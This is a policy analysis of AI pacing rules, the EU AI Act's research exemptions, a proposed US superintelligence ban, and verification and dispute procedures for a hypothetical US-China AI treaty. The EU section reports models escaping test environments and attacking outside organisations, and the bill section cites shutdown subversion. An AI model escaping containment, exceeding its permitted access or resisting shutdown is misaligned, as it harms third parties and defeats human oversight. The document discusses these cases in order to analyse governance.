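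Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used an economic model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Committing a fixed share to safety early had little downside in the model, unless safety work also advanced capability. Taking compute from customers for early safety work reduced the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested, which also cut capability research, lowered it by less than one further percentage point. If this holds outside the model, governments could require a minimum share for safety instead of capping capability research. Companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, so the boundary between safety and capability research would still matter.

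Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can identify all and only the work that will improve capabilities. They would rather restrict some harmless projects than miss one that speeds up AI, and they would largely ignore projects that use little compute. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if experts could not agree on which projects qualified. Dropping it would make the rule easier to apply but remove one of its main benefits, since companies could no longer move the compute they saved into safety research.

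Other rules depend less on the purpose of each project. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option to make companies spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a "deployment lag", under which a company could use only models above a certain age for AI research. An auditor can check a model's age without deciding whether a project is about safety, but would still have to know which jobs were AI research. elifland and romeo tentatively prefer a compute cap, or a cap combined with a deployment lag.

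### Could a declared 17 per cent break a 20 per cent cap?

Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic steps of logging, classification and disclosure. They argue that with extra auditing "we could limit error to ~6%". In their summary of that argument, they do not specify whether this means 6 percentage points of all compute or 6 per cent of the declared figure.

The difference between an error of 6 per cent and one of 6 percentage points matters near a cap. Suppose a company declares that 17 per cent of its compute went to capabilities research, and the cap is 20 per cent. If the error is 6 per cent of the declared figure, the true share is between about 16 and 18 per cent, and the company has complied. If the error is 6 percentage points, the true share could be anywhere from 11 to 23 per cent. A suspicious government could then point out that the declaration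 is compatible with a breach, even if a trusting one accepted it. With an error that large, a declaration would have to be below 14 per cent to rule out a breach and above 26 per cent to prove one.

A company trying to cheat would want to understate its share, so the range from 17 to 23 per cent deserves more attention than the range below 17. Under the 15 per cent cap that Larsen and Dean suggest, a company would have to declare less than 9 per cent to remove all doubt that it had complied. Governments could allow for the error by setting the cap below the level they wanted, but honest companies would then have to give up research that the intended cap would have permitted.

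### The European research exemption

Regulators and lawyers are already arguing over where permitted testing ends. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after escaping a test environment. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google later reported a similar incident with its Gemini model.

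The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

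The companies have admitted the break-ins, so the legal dispute is about whether the AI Act applied to the tests. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

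Article 2(6) probably offers the companies little protection. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads it as covering only models that a developer trains and uses internally for research alone, and a company testing a future product also has a commercial purpose. Article 2(8) gives them a better argument because it depends on timing, though it would help less if the model being tested was already on sale.

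Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company has clearly reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing partly by its aim of gathering data outside a laboratory, so the companies could reply that they never meant to test their models on outsiders. A court could therefore treat the same break-in as a laboratory accident or a real-world test, depending on whether it gives more weight to the companies' intent or to the result.

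The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main pre-training run. This view makes practical sense, since a test can cause harm long before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, answered that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that experts disagree on how it applies to models still in testing.

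A court could reconcile these views by ruling that a developer who sells a model must also have managed its risks before the sale. A developer might then avoid the law by never selling its most dangerous model. This gap may be small, because *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that a model also comes under the law once a company uses it in its own systems.

### The American superintelligence bill

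In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It has not passed. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or greater than those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, so its definitions could influence a treaty.

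The summary does not state whether a system must match an average person or the best expert, or on how many tasks. Existing models outperform most people on many written tests, so they might qualify under the lower standard. The word "easily" is also unclear, because a developer might be able to give a model a missing skill with a week of further training, which is easy for a large company but not for most others.

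The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, meaning signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors' summary does not use the word "precursor", but it lists "subverting shutdown commands" and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as examples of dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would have developers remove.

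The second example could cover very different sets of models, depending on whether the forbidden trait is an ability or a tendency. A security company may ask a model to break into the company's own network to find weaknesses, which takes the same skills as attacking someone else's. "Unauthorized" refers only to whether the owner gave permission. If the trait is the ability to carry out such attacks, it covers every model that is good at this kind of security testing. If the trait is a tendency to attack without permission, regulators would need evidence of how a model behaves, and a developer could dismiss one break-in as a testing accident.

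The models that broke into other organisations in 2026 clearly had the ability, and arguably the tendency. Reason's objection is therefore correct about how far the bill could reach, at least if ability is enough. But Sanders and Casar may have intended that reach, because an agency could only remove capabilities that some systems had already developed.

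## From a disputed workload to accusation or withdrawal, and rules that might prevent it

This invented case shows how an accusation under an AI treaty might develop. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and to permit inference at declared sites. A joint technical office reads meters at the sites, and a private commission handles questions about compliance. One site, in Inner Mongolia, has 4,096 chips equivalent to H100s, arranged in 64 groups of 64. Its operator has declared that the chips run a chatbot for businesses.

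### A disputed cluster in Inner Mongolia

One Monday, traffic between the groups rises from about 26 megabytes a second to 640 gigabytes a second. The groups could be jointly training a model. If it had 100 billion weights, each group would send about 200 gigabytes of proposed changes in each exchange, and one exchange every 20 seconds would produce this traffic. At 40 per cent of full speed, the site would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven days.

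A permitted change could have the same effect. As a model reads a document, its chips store working notes, perhaps 200 kilobytes for each token. An operator can have some groups of chips read documents while others write the answers. This may use the chips more efficiently, but the notes then have to travel between groups. If 32 groups each read 100,000 tokens a second, together they would also send out 640 gigabytes a second.

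Detailed records could probably show which explanation was correct. In training, all the groups would exchange changes in regular bursts. The chatbot's notes would flow one way, from the groups that read to the groups that write, and their volume would rise and fall with customer demand. But to protect companies' methods, the two governments had agreed that the meters would report only hourly totals for each site.

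If the governments had tested the meters on both kinds of work before signing, the office would know that an hourly total cannot distinguish them, and it would ask for a short sample of detailed records. Without such a test, an analyst might accurately report "traffic consistent with training", and officials in Washington could easily mistake that for a finding that training had taken place.

On Wednesday the American commissioner raises the matter privately. The operator replies that it has reorganised its chatbot and that the software is a trade secret. An honest company could give the same answer as a cheating one. If the United States asked only for the direction and timing of the traffic, the Chinese government might agree. If it demanded the software, China would suspect an attempt to steal it, and American officials might then treat China's refusal as evidence of guilt. If the commission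 allowed 30 days for a reply, the site would have time for four banned runs before the deadline.

On Friday a senator who voted against the agreement publishes the leaked hourly totals and accuses China of training a banned model. Washington already has opponents of this kind, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who titled their paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. The White House knows the operator's explanation but has promised to keep it private, so the public hears only the accusation. The Chinese government responds by complaining about an American military site that Chinese inspectors cannot enter.

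The governments could still settle the dispute if they had agreed beforehand on what to publish after a leak, such as the reading, the meters' known error rate and the date of the office's report. China's complaint could even help, because each side could offer the other the same test. The dispute becomes much harder to settle if both leaders say they are certain before the office has finished.

The following week the American president has to decide whether to stay in the agreement. Let q be the probability that China is cheating, V the value to the United States of an agreement that both sides keep, and L its loss from staying in while China cheats. If the only choices are to stay or leave, leaving is better when

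q × L > (1 − q) × V, or q > V/(V + L).

If L equals V, the president should leave only if cheating is more likely than not. If L is nine times V, perhaps because one secret run could give China a lasting lead, any probability above 10 per cent justifies leaving. Better evidence changes q, while a rule that pauses the suspicious work during the inquiry reduces L, so the rule can preserve an agreement while the evidence is still ambiguous.

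### How doubt can feed on itself

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not from seismic experts. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

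Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, and each would gain only some warning of the other's progress. Even this modest bargain could run into a feedback loop:

1. A government that fears spying limits what monitors can see.
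2. Limited access leaves doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents in the other country use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Monitors need more access to meet that standard, which increases the fear of spying.

The loop combines Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrets with Gallagher's about "adequate" verification. Daley adds that AI would speed up the loop. Software could combine seemingly harmless records of when chips are busy or broken with power use, satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected government also has to consider what future software might extract from stored records, so better monitoring technology can make it less willing to accept monitors.

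The case in Inner Mongolia is one pass through this loop. The negotiators withheld detailed records because they feared spying. The hourly totals left doubt, which the senator could use to insist on seeing the software. Daley expects some such demands to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He would require governments to support any new demand for access with tested evidence.

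Daley explains why a technical improvement may not bring an agreement closer, but he does not show how strong each link in his argument is. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted extensive inspections in the INF Treaty despite similar fears. Daley also assumes that each government wants warning of the other's progress. He concedes that a government expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to join, and the agreement would then fail before any dispute over access.

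### The case for optimism

In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues concluded that verification was a few years away, even under assumptions deliberately chosen to make the problem hard. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work. If any of these assumptions is too pessimistic, verification should be easier.

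They concede that satellites and spies reveal little about what chips are computing, so the inspected government has to cooperate. They base their confidence on cryptography, which already protects communication across the Internet, and on combining several imperfect checks.

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how the two countries might cooperate (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It proposes turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". In Inner Mongolia, the operator would find it hard to prove that nobody trained a banned model, but could more easily prove that a particular program produced the traffic, or that the traffic flowed one way.

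Shih and colleagues discuss three ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the disputed cluster, these might mean interviewing the operator's engineers, checking a cryptographic proof about the program, and building meters or limits into the network. They consider the three complementary, but warn that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

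Daley is less hopeful about protecting secrets. He calls for "filterability", meaning that monitors should be able to learn whether a government is complying and nothing else, and that the inspected government should be able to check this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but he considers it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile government. His main disagreement with Harack and colleagues is over how much engineering can achieve. Daley's political objection would remain even if the engineers succeeded, because a cryptographic proof cannot determine how much risk a government should accept.

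### Remedies to prepare before a dispute

The parties to the ABM Treaty wrote their agreed statements of 1978 and 1997 after disputes had already begun. An AI agreement could instead require the parties to revise its definitions on a schedule, so that they could classify a new way of running a chatbot before it caused an alarm. Revisions every six months might be too slow, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute allowed under a fixed limit would accomplish about 1.7 times as much after six months. Each revision would also reopen negotiations, and either government could block it to win a concession on another issue.

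Scher and colleagues offer a compromise in the MIRI draft. The head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A company's work might therefore become illegal overnight and legal again a month later, so the parties would need a rule for jobs already under way.

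Separate sites for permitted uses would make some evidence easier to interpret. The START treaty of 1991 barred the parties from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, and the MIRI draft similarly calls for governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. If the site in Inner Mongolia had been built with slow links between groups, its operator could not have produced the disputed traffic. But separation is expensive, because a company that can't train models on its chatbot's chips at quiet times leaves them idle. If customers used 60 per cent of the site's capacity on average, the unused part would equal about 1,600 chips. Separation also does not stop an inference site from producing material used to train models elsewhere.

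Advance notice of unusual workloads would have helped the operator, because a warning that the chatbot was about to change would have made the traffic less surprising. A cheating operator could use the same notice as a cover story, but it would have to choose the story before learning what the meters recorded. Inspectors could then look for contradictions. Honest companies would object that notices reveal their plans and methods to competitors. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring notice only of the expected change in traffic or power, not the reason for it.

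Joint trials before signature, modelled on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, would help more. Engineers could run known jobs on a test cluster while monitors who did not know the answers tried to identify which were training. If the monitors correctly cleared all 100 inference jobs in a trial, their true false-alarm rate would probably be below 3 per cent. Both governments would then know, before any senator published a reading, that a country with 200 honest sites could still produce up to six false alarms.

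Trials could also settle technical disagreements. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article, cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart had doubted this would be possible if a government disguised its training. The article proposes tests in working Australian data centres, since Australia has no leading AI laboratory to protect. It acknowledges that China may not regard an American ally as neutral, so China would probably want to run its own trials.

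A trial on cooperative operators may provide little evidence about a determined cheat, who could use published results to learn what to avoid. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides keep the methods secret but publish the conclusions and margins of error. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas later used to monitor the nuclear test ban, and Daley warns that AI would change too much in that time.

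Governments could reduce the fear of spying with monitoring that reveals only whether a site is complying. Writing for Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Proving that something did not happen is harder, because the proof has to cover every chip and every hour.

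A device would also reveal less if it reported only whether a site is within the rules, rather than whether it is training. Reports of training would reveal the schedule of permitted runs, whereas a compliant site would always give the same answer, which reveals almost nothing else. But if the device reported a breach in Inner Mongolia, a bare "no" would give the commission nothing to examine and an honest operator no way to explain it. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance how to release more detail after an alarm and who could see it.

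### Remedies once a reading looks suspicious

A private consultative body like the ABM Treaty's commission, which handled the case of the Soviet air-defence radar in the 1970s, would let the operator explain the workload or stop it before the accusation became public. But that commission met only about twice a year, and the disputed cluster could finish a banned run in a week. An AI commission would need permanent staff who could answer within a day or two. It would also need a way to respond to leaks, since confidentiality prevented the White House from answering the senator. For example, it could agree to publish a short joint account of any case that became public.

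Challenge inspections, which a government can demand at short notice, would provide stronger evidence. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours. The inspectors would also need reliable logs or the contents of the chips' memory, and a company could object that these would expose its secrets.

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop a challenge inspection, so the accused government cannot block one alone. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, however, challenge inspections need approval from an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Even a strong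 right to inspect may go unused. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, perhaps because a request is itself an accusation.

Graded responses would give governments options between ignoring a reading and leaving the agreement. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. Daley's examples are closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets. Suspending market access may have limited force between the United States and China, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

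A better first step might be to slow the links between groups of chips. If the office limited traffic in Inner Mongolia to 1 per cent of the disputed level, each exchange of changes would take 33 minutes instead of 20 seconds. The operator could keep its chatbot running for customers, though less efficiently, by returning to the older arrangement, in which each group both reads and writes. A single group of 64 chips would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by itself, so the limit would give the governments more time.

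This measure would be less effective if training came to need less traffic. Any automatic penalty would also affect honest sites after a false alarm, while the accused government or its allies could block a penalty that requires a vote. The parties could make the first steps automatic but mild and easy to reverse, and require a decision for harsher ones.

### Who bears the cost of doubt?

The MIRI draft sets a severe default: operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. In a doubtful case, the operator and its country therefore lose the use of the chips. If the chips kept running during an inquiry, other countries would instead face the risk that a banned run was under way.

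The direct cost of a short shutdown need not be large. At the drafters' price for H100s, the chips in Inner Mongolia would cost about $128 million. Spread over four years, that is about $88,000 a day, or $1.2 million for two weeks. The operator would also lose income and perhaps customers. A hospital that relied on the chatbot might suffer more than the operator.

The choice of default depends more on how dangerous a missed violation would be than on verification. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, so they would accept many needless shutdowns to prevent one secret run. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth or military strength would accept far fewer. It might also suspect that a rival would raise doubts just to keep its chips idle. Rivals would be less tempted to do this if the agreement limited the number or length of shutdowns each year, or if it required an accuser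 to switch off an equal number of its own chips.

The default could also apply far beyond suspicious sites. An agreement signed before the verification technology was ready could require operators to shut down most large clusters. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this by initially giving inspectors continuous physical access.

The draft's voting rules may weaken the default. The United States and China could each veto decisions by the technical body, so China could apparently veto an order to switch off the chips in Inner Mongolia. Monitored training runs, by contrast, need approval from both countries' inspectors. If the drafters applied this rule to doubtful inference workloads, the default would be much stronger, but each government could then keep its rival's chips switched off by withholding approval.

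Another provision, in Article II, has the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. This avoids the arguments about intent that governments have under the Biological Weapons Convention. It would not have helped in the Inner Mongolia dispute, because the governments disagreed about whether any training had taken place.

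### Disputes and withdrawal under the MIRI draft

Article I of the draft commits the parties to a dispute process intended to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". These actions go further than the remedies in most earlier treaties. Governments would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could eventually disable the chips of a country that kept violating the agreement. The table compares these arrangements with two earlier treaties.

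| | ABM Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | Private commission with no power to rule | Meeting of the parties by consensus, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Dispute process; Executive Council decides by consensus |
| Response to a breach | Other party may suspend its obligations or leave | Security Council may investigate and act | Sanctions, then possible action to disable chips |
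| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Three months | Drafters expect withdrawals and limit preparations for them |
| Position after withdrawal | Free to build missile defences | No longer bound by the convention | Loses access to chips and may face action by the parties |

In a dispute between its two strongest members, the United States and China, the MIRI draft has much the same weakness as the earlier treaties. Both governments would have to agree to any decision by the Executive Council, so the Council could not rule against either of them, just as the ABM Treaty's commission could not rule against the Soviet Union. Under the draft, however, each government could then consider protective action without a ruling that both accepted. A failed dispute process would therefore be more dangerous than under the ABM Treaty, because a treaty partner might attack a data centre instead of merely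 withdrawing.

Under the MIRI draft, if a country withdrew, the remaining parties would refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment for making them, as they would with any other non-party. They would also try to prevent it from developing superintelligence. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, partly to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves.

These rules address a real danger, since a government could use an agreement to gather chips and then withdraw and keep them. They might deter a country that depends on foreign chips, but they are less convincing for the United States or China, because the remaining parties could not easily force either to obey, and trying to disable either country's data centres could start a war. Governments might also be less willing to join an agreement they could never freely leave. Scher and colleagues propose approaching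 the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which would let governments test how disputes are handled before the penalties became so severe.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They have not agreed to limit training. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating. The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November.

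The incident channel could one day carry a question about a disputed cluster, but it is meant for a government to report its own accidents, which is a different task from finding out whether a rival has cheated. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

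Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the less established outlet BigGo Finance, reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Even if this is correct, a promise to establish guardrails does not yet specify which workloads are forbidden. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

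Both governments would also have to decide who could speak for them on technical questions. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, published in July 2026, finds that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. It predicts a layered set of arrangements instead of a single treaty. These could begin sooner than a treaty, but a disputed workload might then involve several offices, none with the power to settle the dispute.

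*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support technology for pacing AI development. But the AI safety accords that companies and governments have signed so far are voluntary, and no international body has the authority to rule on whether a cluster was training a model or answering customers. In arms control, Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of all agreements have no oversight.
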